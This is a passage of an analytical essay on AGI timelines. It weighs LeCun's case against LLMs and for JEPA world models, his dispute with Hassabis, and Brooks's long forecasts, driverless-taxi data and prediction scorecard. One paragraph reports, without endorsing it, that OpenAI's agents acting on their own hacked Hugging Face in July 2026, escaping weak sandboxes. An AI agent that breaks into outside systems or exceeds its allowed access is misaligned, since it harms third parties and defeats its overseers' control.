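LeCun may have suggested an even longer timeline at the India AI Impact Summit in February. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that, when asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he replied "Possibly not in mine". The reply makes sense only if the question mentioned a lifetime. LeCun was 65, so he may have meant several decades. But he was talking about superintelligence, and one partly reported joke isn't enough to attribute a 2050 forecast to him.

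LeCun made his harshest remark on dates in December 2025, when he called people "bloviating about AGI in a year or two" completely delusional. The remark applied to Musk, who predicted that month that AGI would arrive in 2026, but not to Hassabis, whose forecast was then five to ten years. Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, came closer to the timeline LeCun criticized when he said that month that a "minimal AGI", able to do many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

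### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a piece of arithmetic that he used in lectures from 2023. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every step has a probability e of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n steps is then still correct with probability

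P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 steps is correct about 37% of the time. At 1,000 steps the figure is about 0.004%, or one answer in 23,000. Long answers seem hopeless, even though a model that is right at 99% of steps is not obviously a bad one.

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions fail in practice. Errors are not independent, because a model tends to either understand a problem or misunderstand it. A model that makes no errors on nine problems in ten, and errs on 10% of the steps in the tenth, still has an average error rate of 1%, but it gets about 90% of its 1,000-step answers right. METR's tests of GPT-5 suggest that real errors cluster like this. The model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length, which would be very unlikely if it failed at random steps.

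Most errors are also recoverable. If the model corrects a share c of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from e to e × (1 − c). Correcting 90% of them reduces a 1% error rate to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct 1,000-step answer rises from 0.004% to about 37%. Correcting 99% raises it to about 90%. A programming agent corrects errors when it runs its code, finds a failure and rewrites the faulty line.

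Even if both assumptions hold, the formula sets no upper limit on length. The length at which half the answers are correct is roughly 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles that length. METR's 50% horizon grew about seventeenfold from GPT-5 to the best models of November 2026. Under LeCun's formula, the rate of fatal errors per hour of work fell by the same factor. The argument explains why long tasks are harder than short ones, but it is incomplete without a reason for e to stop falling, which the formula doesn't provide.

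LeCun left this argument out of his Brown slides. In an interview with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, he gave a better argument, about coverage (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*). Developers pay experts to write model answers and train the LLM on them, but people can ask an endless variety of questions, and each extension of the coverage costs more. On questions outside it, he says, a system that seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". This is a fair description of a familiar failure, though it applies least to programs and proofs, an exception LeCun makes himself. A computer can check those, and developers can train on far more of them than any expert could write.

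### What a child sees and what an LLM reads

LeCun's second argument is about data. In the Brown slides, he compares the text in a typical LLM's training set with the visual data that reaches a child's brain in four years.

| | LLM | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 30 trillion tokens | 16,000 waking hours |
| Bytes | 3 per token | About 1 per second in each of 2 million optic nerve fibres |
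| Total | 0.9 × 10^14 bytes | 1.1 × 10^14 bytes |

By the age of four, a child has taken in about a fifth more bytes than the LLM's training text contains, mostly through sight. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read that text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never be enough for human-level AI, which also needs real-world data.

The figures are rough but plausible. It is less clear what they establish, because a byte from the optic nerve is very different from a byte of text. One second of vision is nearly the same as the next, while people write text to pass on what they think is worth knowing. The repetition in vision may help a learner by making patterns easier to find, but a byte count doesn't measure how much a child or a model has learned. Children who are born blind miss nearly all of these 10^14 bytes and still grow up with normal intelligence. They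 also learn from touch, hearing and their own movement, so their case doesn't show that text is enough, but it does suggest that the volume of visual data is not what makes children intelligent.

LeCun's own research supports this. In 2025 his team at Meta built V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake. It still can't do most of what a four-year-old can. It lacks something other than video, either the right design or a child's freedom to act on the world and see what happens.

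LeCun's observation that AI lags in the physical world holds up better than his explanation for it. AI can pass the bar exam, he says, but nobody has a robot that can clear the table, which any ten-year-old can do without practice. Nor has anyone built a Level 5 car, one that drives itself anywhere and in all conditions, despite millions of hours of recordings of people driving. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, but only within limited areas. What people find easy is hard for machines, and often the reverse, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox. Hassabis largely accepts the point but hopes that video-generating models can supply the missing understanding, while LeCun thinks they are another dead end.

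### Acting without predicting

LeCun's main complaint about LLM-based agents is that they act without predicting what their actions will do. In his Brown slides, he divides agents into two kinds. One maps a situation directly to an action, much as a person reacts by habit. The other uses a world model to predict the state that would follow from each possible action, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to its goal. LeCun puts LLM-based agents in the first group. Kahn reports that LeCun said at Davos in January that he "cannot imagine that we can build agentic systems" without the ability to predict consequences.

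He was more careful in the interview with Manyika, where he said that a "pure LLM" does no search. He accepted that some systems do search, in "a very primitive form", by having an LLM produce many candidate answers and a second network pick the best. This concession applies to much of what the laboratories now sell, since agents in 2026 write plans, try things out, read the results and change course. Few are pure LLMs in his sense.

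The rest of LeCun's argument is about quality. He thinks a system should search among abstract representations of the world, as he believes people do, and that searching among strings of words is a poor substitute. Judging by METR's week-long tasks, the substitute has worked well in software, where a system can try an action with little effort and easily undo a bad edit. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, and a doctor can't undo giving the wrong treatment, so predicting the result in advance matters much more in their work. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest in the domains where AI has made the least progress.

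In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He may be right about whose fault it was. But breaking into another company's systems normally takes a long series of actions that depend on one another, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such agents can't plan, though it fits better with his view that they don't weigh the consequences.

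The DeepMind researcher Adam Brown disputed LeCun's premise in an earlier debate with him. Brown argued that predicting the next token is a simple rule that, at massive scale, produces complexity that people perceive as understanding. If Brown is right, an LLM could acquire something like a world model without anyone designing one, whereas LeCun thinks someone has to design it.

### How a JEPA works

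LeCun proposes a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability of coming next. Nobody can do this for every possible next frame of a video, and models that try to predict the pixels tend to produce a blur. JEPA is meant to predict only the predictable parts of a scene, such as where a thrown ball is going, and ignore details such as the movement of each blade of grass.

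Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known large example. Training begins with a video clip, y, from which the researchers remove patches to leave an incomplete clip, x. A network called the encoder, E, turns x into a representation, which is a long list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, P, receives that representation together with markers, m, that show where the missing patches were, and predicts the representations of those patches. Another copy of the encoder, E′, processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the difference between the two:

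loss = | P(m, E(x)) − E′(y) |

Because both terms are representations, the system never has to draw the missing patches, and the encoder can leave out any detail that doesn't help with prediction.

That freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gave the same output for every clip, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by making E′ a slowly updated average of earlier versions of E, which training can't adjust directly. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a simpler remedy, a penalty that forces the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution so they can't all be the same. Its loss has two terms and one setting to tune, compared with six settings for the closest earlier method.

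So far the model only fills gaps in videos. To make it useful for acting, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on robot video. The new predictor takes the current representation, z, the position of the arm, s, and a proposed action, and predicts the representation of the next frame. It can feed its own prediction back in to look several actions ahead. A person then specifies the goal with a photograph, which the encoder turns into z_goal, and the robot plans by minimising a cost:

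cost(a_1, …, a_T) = | P(a_1, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal |

It looks for the actions whose predicted result is most like the photograph. In one set of tests, it sampled 800 candidates, kept the best, sampled again around those, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm carried out only the first action, then the process began again from a new camera image.

The encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are both transformers, so LeCun objects more to what the laboratories train their networks to predict than to the transformer itself.

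### What V-JEPA 2 has shown

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of the system that takes actions into account, on robot arms in two laboratories. They had trained it on less than 62 hours of robot video, none of it from either laboratory, without rewards or instructions for the particular tasks. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on more than a million of these recordings before the researchers adapted it to the same collection of robot video. Each model made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

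| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 attempts per task, an 80% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%. The gap on most tasks is too large for this uncertainty to explain, so the experiment shows that a model can learn mostly by watching, train on a little robot data and then work in a room it has never seen.

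In a second comparison relevant to the disagreement about video generators, researchers in one laboratory replaced V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a model that generates video, to plan a robot's actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never managed to pick up an object and place it. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and succeeded with the cup 80% of the time and with the box half the time. Both succeeded 20% of the time at grasping a box. This is good evidence that planning without generating pixels saves a lot of computation. It is weaker evidence that video generators can't control robots, because Cosmos was so slow that the researchers let it consider only 80 candidates at a time, against 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, and they knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

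That is still far short of a child clearing the table. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave the robot three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. They also fixed how many steps it should spend on each. People had therefore done much of the planning by breaking the task into parts. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps of a pick-and-place attempt take nearly five minutes.

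The compounding-error argument also applies to LeCun's own designs when they make longer plans. Assran and colleagues write that predictions get less accurate as the model feeds them back into itself, and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Maes and colleagues report the same accumulation of error. Both papers address this by having the system act, look again and replan. LLM-based agents recover from mistakes in the same way, so it is hard to argue that replanning solves the problem for a JEPA but not for an LLM.

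LeWorldModel, a March 2026 system by Maes and colleagues, is much smaller, with 15 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours and plans up to 48 times as fast as a rival that relies on a large pretrained image encoder. In a simulated task of pushing a block into place, its success rate was 18% higher than that of an earlier JEPA, but it did worse than both of these rivals in the simplest environment, two connected rooms. The researchers also measured its "surprise", the gap between what it predicted and what happened. Surprise jumped when an object suddenly teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. The model seems to have learned that things don't vanish and reappear, which psychologists test for in infants in much the same way. It can still plan only over short horizons, and it was tested only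 in simulation.

LeCun acknowledges that long-horizon planning is still missing. He told the Brown audience that the "big secret of AI" is that nobody knows how to do hierarchical planning, which means planning at several levels of detail. His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport requires finding a taxi, which begins with going down to the street. Nobody plans the journey as millions of muscle movements. LeCun hopes that a stack of JEPAs will do this kind of planning, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. Until someone builds one, his evidence against LLMs is better than his evidence for the alternative. That is a good reason for his long timeline, because any date he gave would depend on an invention that he says nobody has made.

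### The quarrel with Hassabis over "general"

The only direct public exchange between LeCun and Hassabis on the subject took place in December 2025, five months before the keynote. On a podcast called The Information Bottleneck, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't perceive the problems that are beyond us. He gave the example of chess, at which he said "we suck". A cheap computer beats nearly everyone, he argued, because people lack the memory to explore enough possible moves.

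Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he was impressed that people had invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

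Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that Musk posted only "Demis is right". His support doesn't show that he and Hassabis agreed about dates.

LeCun replied to Hassabis that their disagreement was largely about words. He conceded that a brain is Turing complete in theory, but said that it is hopelessly inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishing fraction of all possible functions. Arithmetic supports his point about functions. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs must cover 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. With 60 inputs, writing down one arbitrary rule takes more than a quintillion bits, probably more than a brain can store. In February, Goldfeder and colleagues made the same argument at greater length, naming both Hassabis and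 Musk. They write that even if brains are Turing complete, people have finite time, memory and attention, and so are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense.

Hassabis's point about Turing machines is weak for a different reason. An old home computer can also compute anything computable if given unlimited time and memory, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. He was talking about learning, which is more demanding than computing, but the appeal to unlimited resources still leaves out what makes a brain impressive. His remark about inventing chess is a stronger argument because it concerns what people have managed with limited brains.

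I think most readers would agree that LeCun is right about the word "general", but his point does little to weaken Hassabis's forecast. Nearly all of those 2^1,024 rules are patternless tables that no one will ever need, so it doesn't matter if a machine can't learn them. LeCun told Manyika that by AGI people really mean human-level AI, and that he is sure it will come. Hassabis's forecast requires only human-level AI, so dropping the word "general" would not change his 2030 date.

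In December the two men argued about whether human intelligence is general, but not about when machines will match it. They agree more about what current systems lack than their insults suggest. Hassabis said at Davos that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs" and that current systems could not learn well from a few examples, an ability close to the one LeCun calls intelligence. LeCun said in a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, and Hassabis has not claimed that it would. They disagree about whether the missing abilities can be added to existing systems. Hassabis thinks they probably can be, within a few years, while LeCun wants to start again from a different foundation.

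LeCun and Hassabis each have a business that depends on whether LLMs can reach human-level intelligence. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion on the premise that world models will succeed where LLMs fail, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Becher's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, expected to need about a year to get the first usable technology into a product. LeCun complains that the industry has staked hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence, and Google's share of that money gives Hassabis at least as strong a motive to defend his position. Brown University's account of the lecture treats AMI Labs' funding as a sign that investors are coming round to LeCun, but by LeCun's own figure it is less than one per cent of what they have put into LLMs.

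LeCun's motive probably had little to do with how he formed his view. He already held it at Meta, where he called the alternative "advanced machine intelligence", and after leaving he said at Davos that this view had made him unpopular at the company. But his motive may well affect how confidently he now states the view, because a founder who has raised a billion dollars can't easily say that LLMs might work after all. AMI Labs also needs more than his criticism of LLMs to be correct, since its bet on JEPA would still fail if LLMs proved a dead end and some other design replaced them.

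## Rodney Brooks: AGI could be 300 years away

LeCun wants to replace LLMs with a different kind of neural network. Rodney Brooks goes further and suggests that intelligence may not be a matter of computation at all. If he is right, nobody will reach AGI by writing better programs. His date for AGI is the latest of anyone in the dispute.

Brooks is an Australian-born roboticist who started in AI as a graduate student in 1976. He directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, by his count in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). He is now chief technology officer of Robust.AI, which makes robot carts for warehouses. Hiltzik, a newspaper columnist who admires Brooks's campaign against technological hype, calls him "nothing like a Luddite".

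### Where the number comes from

For a book published in 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked AI researchers when they expected AGI. Eighteen gave a year, and the average was 2099. Brooks said 2200. In May 2019, Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that he wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks.

The 300-year figure comes from *iRobot Founder*, journalist Om Malik's interview with Brooks, which the technology newsletter Crazy Stupid Tech published on 29 September 2025. Brooks says that AGI "could be 300 years away" because researchers are working with "the wrong kind of stuff". Headlines tend to omit the "could be". Brooks was describing what would follow if researchers had misunderstood the nature of intelligence, and he didn't say how likely that was. The transcript attributes the words just before this passage, "Do you want my really crazy stuff?", to Malik,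 but Brooks almost certainly said them.

| When Brooks spoke | What he said | Target date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | His answer to Ford | 2200 | 182 years |
| May 2019 | The answer he wished he had given | 2300 | 281 years |
| September 2025 | AGI "could be 300 years away" | 2325, taken literally | 300 years |

Brooks added a century to his date between 2018 and 2019 without naming any discovery or failure that justified it. The number is better read as "very far off" than as an estimate.

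He was also less isolated in 2018 than he later suggested. The other seventeen answers to Ford average about 2093, so his raised the average by only six years. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a post from around 2020, Brooks wrote that in surveys he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person. In Ford's survey, his wait of 182 years was at most two and a half times as long as the next longest, because at least one other person must have answered 2093 or later, a wait of 75 years or more.

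Brooks defines AGI much as Hassabis does, so their definitions don't explain the gap between their forecasts. He told Malik that it meant a machine that could do "all the things we do with our brain", while Hassabis's standard is all human cognitive capabilities. In a 2017 essay, Brooks wrote that he would never have started working on AI if he hadn't believed AGI was possible in principle, but that people may not be clever enough to build it. He illustrated that limit to Malik with orcas, which solve hard problems when they hunt seals but will never smelt metal.

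### Whether thinking is computation

Brooks told Malik that Isaac Newton spent more than half his life on alchemy because he thought turning lead into gold was a chemical problem. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, but the nucleus determines whether an atom is lead or gold. Nobody knew about the nucleus then, so skill at chemistry couldn't have helped him. Brooks also compares AI with rocketry, where reaching orbit takes fuel and a longer program is no substitute. He points out that several sciences of life and mind adopted computation as their main metaphor between 1945 and 1965, and asks whether they had good reason to. If they didn't, today's AI researchers, like Newton, lack the knowledge their problem requires.

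Nobody has proved that everything a brain does is computation, so the doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't lead to a date. Physicists first deliberately turned one element into another about 190 years after Newton's death in 1727, but only eight years after Ernest Rutherford discovered the nucleus, so nearly all of the wait was for the idea. If AGI also depends on an idea that nobody has had, it could follow within a decade of someone having it. Nobody can say when that will be, so the argument is as consistent with AGI in 2045 as in 2325.

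The comparison with rockets is weaker. Simulating a rocket doesn't lift anything, but a program can find a real proof, as AI did for open mathematical problems in 2026. Most human thinking has a result of this kind, such as an answer, a plan or a decision. For the comparison to hold, Brooks would need to name some part of thinking that doesn't.

Brooks's own account of language models weakens his argument. He told Malik that if someone had explained LLMs to him 15 years earlier, he would have said "There's no way that can work." He had tried a version of the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols without understanding them. Brooks pasted the Chinese for "Who is Ai Weiwei?" into ChatGPT and got back a biography of the artist. He accepts that this challenges the belief that language depends on special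 structures in the human brain, but he still regards an LLM as an encoding of information and not as a step towards AGI. Many people thought computation couldn't handle language, so its success should make the "wrong stuff" possibility somewhat less likely than it seemed in 2018. Brooks has nevertheless moved his dates later.

The post from around 2020 makes a different comparison, between AI and flight. Brooks likens early AI to ballooning and gliding, deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible, and human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. In his analogy, no improvement to aeroplanes will get there, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is, so nobody knows how long it will take. He admits that he held the belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards, so the analogy illustrates his view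 but doesn't add evidence for it. It also fits a much earlier date than his. People landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and 66 years after deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 is 2078.

### Driving as a lower bound

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks argued that AGI can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere, because an AGI with human abilities ought to be able to drive, and driving doesn't require all of human intelligence. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had said that driverless cars would join ordinary traffic slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years", or between 2049 and 2069. Brooks concluded that AGI must come even later, and probably much later, because he considered driving "a very low bound".

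The logic holds for any definition of AGI that includes driving. But the dates don't carry over to AGI, because Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual increase over the following decades. Brooks answered that those early services would not be able to drive everywhere, which was true, but the 30 to 50 years still measured adoption. Brooks himself has since warned, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, against confusing the time that research takes with the time that deployment takes, and he writes that even software usually needs 20 years or more to spread. A technology can exist long before most people use it, so slow adoption of driverless cars doesn't limit how soon AGI could be invented.

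Driving is also probably not a low bar for a machine. Most adults can learn to drive and very few can do original mathematics, but AI did original mathematics in 2026, when no car could drive itself everywhere. If machines acquire abilities in a different order from people, driving may be one of the last. AGI would then arrive soon after fully self-driving cars, or perhaps at the same time, rather than centuries later. An AI that was already good at research could also help engineers finish the cars. If it did, a driving forecast that ignored AI progress would be too late.

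### Driverless taxis in late 2026

A Level 4 car, one step below the Level 5 car that LeCun mentions, needs no human to take over within a supported area in suitable conditions. Brooks (2026) noted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company claimed to have reached Level 5. Waymo, the American leader, still operates within mapped service areas. Brooks's bound therefore still stands, but the cars have come much closer to it.

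Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, served five American cities at the end of 2025. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 by 2 September 2026, and other counts from around then range from 13 to 15. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, relays Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, about twice an estimate for August 2025 that Brooks cites. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that in late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week.

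Brooks objects that these cars don't really drive themselves. He describes three groups of people who keep them going. Customer agents take calls from passengers, and gig workers go out to shut doors that someone has left open. Remote staff tell a car what to do when it can't handle a situation, such as to ignore a traffic light because the power is out, but they don't steer it.

That example comes from San Francisco, where a power cut on 20 December 2025 left Waymo cars blocking junctions across the city. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a person. They had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but too many requests came at once and the answers were late. The company said it had introduced the checks out of caution when the service was small, and was updating the cars to act "more decisively" in a power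 cut. In October 2026 Waymo's *From the road* (2026) still called its rides "fully autonomous".

How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help. Brooks (2025) cited reports of once every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that it was "believed to be every few miles". Californian regulators have since published figures that suggest they need it far less often. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September 2026 and made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped. That is one for every 206 miles, or one for every 25 rides. The regulators may not count a quick answer to a car that keeps moving, so Brooks's figure could include help that theirs leaves out. But Brooks relied on hearsay, and his rate is about 70 times theirs if "a few" means three.

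Brooks's argument about dependence is stronger. One stop in 206 miles is a low average, but a power cut can make hundreds of cars request help in the same hour, when human drivers wouldn't have needed it. Still, Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September with nobody at the wheel. If driving is a lower bound on AGI, the evidence of 2026 puts that bound years away, and perhaps a decade or two for snow and country roads. That is much less than the 30 to 50 years Brooks took from Urmson.

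### Judging a machine by one performance

Brooks argues that people confuse performance with competence when they judge machines. People estimate each other's abilities from small samples. For example, someone who explains a disease clearly can probably diagnose it too. Brooks says this habit misleads them about machines, which can do one task superbly and fail at the next.

Brooks cites IBM's program Watson, which beat the champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM said that a physician's assistant with voice recognition might be ready in as little as 18 months. He also cites Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years. Brooks reports that in 2025 the world needed more radiologists than ever. This shows only that software had not replaced them; it may still have matched them at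 reading some kinds of scan. ChatGPT also gave Brooks detailed instructions for a programming job on Apple's chips, using library functions that did not exist. In a Newsweek interview, *The Myth Buster*, he said that LLMs "don't know what's true".

Brooks's warning was more useful when the public could judge a system only by a demonstration. Evaluators such as METR now run models on hundreds of tasks and report the failures, so nobody has to infer a system's competence in software from one performance. By January 2026 Brooks himself had written that coding assistants had made "real progress", in what he called a narrow field. His warning still applies to anyone who extends METR's results to other kinds of work.

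The argument applies to Brooks as well. If we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from its success at a hard task, we can also infer little from its failure at an easy one. A driverless taxi's failure to work out why a delivery truck has blocked the road may be no guide to how soon an AI will run a laboratory. Brooks's claim that driving is a "very low" bound assumes that tasks easy for people come early for machines, and he tells others not to make that kind of inference.

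### The long tail of rare cases

Brooks heard his first talk on autonomous vehicles in 1979. He told Malik that by 1990 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a vehicle driving on the Autobahn at 100 kilometres an hour. Ordinary driving was the easy part, and the decades since have gone into handling the long tail, the huge number of situations that are each very rare but together quite common.

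Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of odd event on the roads, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles. The car will then meet an odd event every 100 miles, but a fleet that drives 33 million miles in three months will see each kind only about three times, which is very little to learn from.

One of these events happened outside Brooks's house in San Francisco. A delivery truck had stopped on his steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. He stood in front of it and made it back up. It tried twice more before turning round, which he thinks it did with a person's help. He writes that any human driver would have understood that the truck was going to leave uphill. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept running into new situations of this sort as the service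 spread. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation with a similar finding. Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but its cars get in the way of emergency crews and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Brooks has turned the long tail into a rule. A robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and every further ten years adds another nine. In symbols, the failure rate t years after the demonstration is at best

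failure rate = 10^−(2 + t/10)

Brooks thinks real work requires four to six nines of reliability, which take 20 to 40 years to reach. This is his best argument for a long timeline, because it comes from his experience building and selling robots. Even if the first convincing demonstration of a general-purpose robot were ten years away, by his rule a reliable one would arrive between 2056 and 2076.

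Waymo's recent figures are a rough test of the pace. One more nine per decade means failures fall by about 6% every three months. Waymo's collisions in California, which include any contact however slight, fell from roughly 10 per million miles in the second quarter of 2026 to 6.0 in the third, a drop of about 40%. Hubbard calculates a drop of 29% per ride. Both are much faster than one nine per decade, though a single quarter could be luck. Stops for remote help stayed at 4.9 per 1,000 miles, which fits Brooks's view that the last unusual cases take the longest to solve.

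### Robot hands and homes

Brooks is most convincing about robots' dexterity, which he predicts will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" in real use beyond 2036. People can pick up things they can't see, sort several small objects within one hand, and steady a pile of parcels with an elbow or a hip. When Brooks reviewed the field in January 2026, humanoid robot makers were mostly showing slow pinching grips, and in live demonstrations a person controlled the hands remotely. He blames the training, which he says treats a robot like a video game character and ignores forces and inertia.

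Some manufacturers agreed with Brooks about the state of their products, and the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that several were trying to calm expectations at an industry event. The chief technology officer of Agility Robotics said that his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". People who sell humanoids have a commercial reason to say the opposite, so their doubts are stronger evidence than Brooks's. His own company sells wheeled carts that leave the picking to human workers, and he complains that investors prefer something "sexy". The V-JEPA 2 tests also support his view, since the robot arms usually failed to grasp a box.

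The same arms, however, usually managed to move a cup after very little training on robot video, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's remark that learning methods have failed to speed up progress. But the arms used a simple gripper, and Brooks was talking about jointed hands. He concedes that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, in warehouses as well as laboratories. The soft suction cup adapts to the object by itself, so the program has less to control.

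Progress may therefore come without anyone copying the hand. Brooks himself expects this, predicting that in 15 years successful "humanoid" robots will have wheels and several arms, and that people will have forgotten today's models (Fortune, 2026). That would be a commercial defeat for the companies now building robots with legs, but it would imply little about AGI, and Hassabis's forecast may not require physical skill.

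Homes are harder for robots to get around than warehouses because every one is different, although a four-year-old can manage on a first visit. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. In the summer of 2026 he wrote that no one had yet done so, and that the "homes" in promotional videos were film sets with wide, clear paths.

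### How his predictions have done

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Few forecasters in the dispute have made themselves so easy to check. In 2019, after Musk had promised a million Teslas able to drive themselves by 2020, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020.

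| Prediction from 2018 | Date he gave | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | LLMs took off in 2023 | Right, by his grading |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar by January 2025 | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies it |
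| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo served about 14 cities | Very probably right |
| A conversational agent with long-term context in general use | 2025 | Fluent conversation, but in January 2026 he still found the memory inadequate | Too optimistic, by his grading |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task, he says | Very probably right |

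The first result gives Brooks too much credit. LLMs are deep neural networks, as he explains elsewhere in the same scorecard, so what arrived in 2023 was a major advance in deep learning, not its successor. He admits, though, that he had "no idea it would be LLMs".

The second is the most important for AGI, because it is the clearest case of a machine doing something years before he thought it could. In January 2025, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had predicted, and that it had arrived eight years early. He declined to count it because people help the cars remotely. He has a category, "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like what he predicted but fall short of what companies had promised. In a Hacker News thread about the scorecard, one reader accused him of "heavy handed rules lawyering". The charge is partly fair, because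 a passenger gets the same ride with or without remote help, though in 2018 most people did take "driverless" to mean without human help.

Brooks relaxed his 50-city test to include services with remote help and still declared himself right a year and a half early. He reasoned that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and couldn't expand fivefold in 2027. Waymo had already passed ten by September, but he is probably still right. The company added nine cities in the first eight months of the year, and at that pace it would have about 32 by the end of 2027.

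Brooks sums up his record as slightly too optimistic overall, but most of his predictions have the form "no earlier than". A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 comes true if it happens in 2029, in 2100 or never. Such forecasts fail only when progress is surprisingly fast, so his many successes show that the hyped early dates were wrong but give almost no evidence of how late the actual dates will be.

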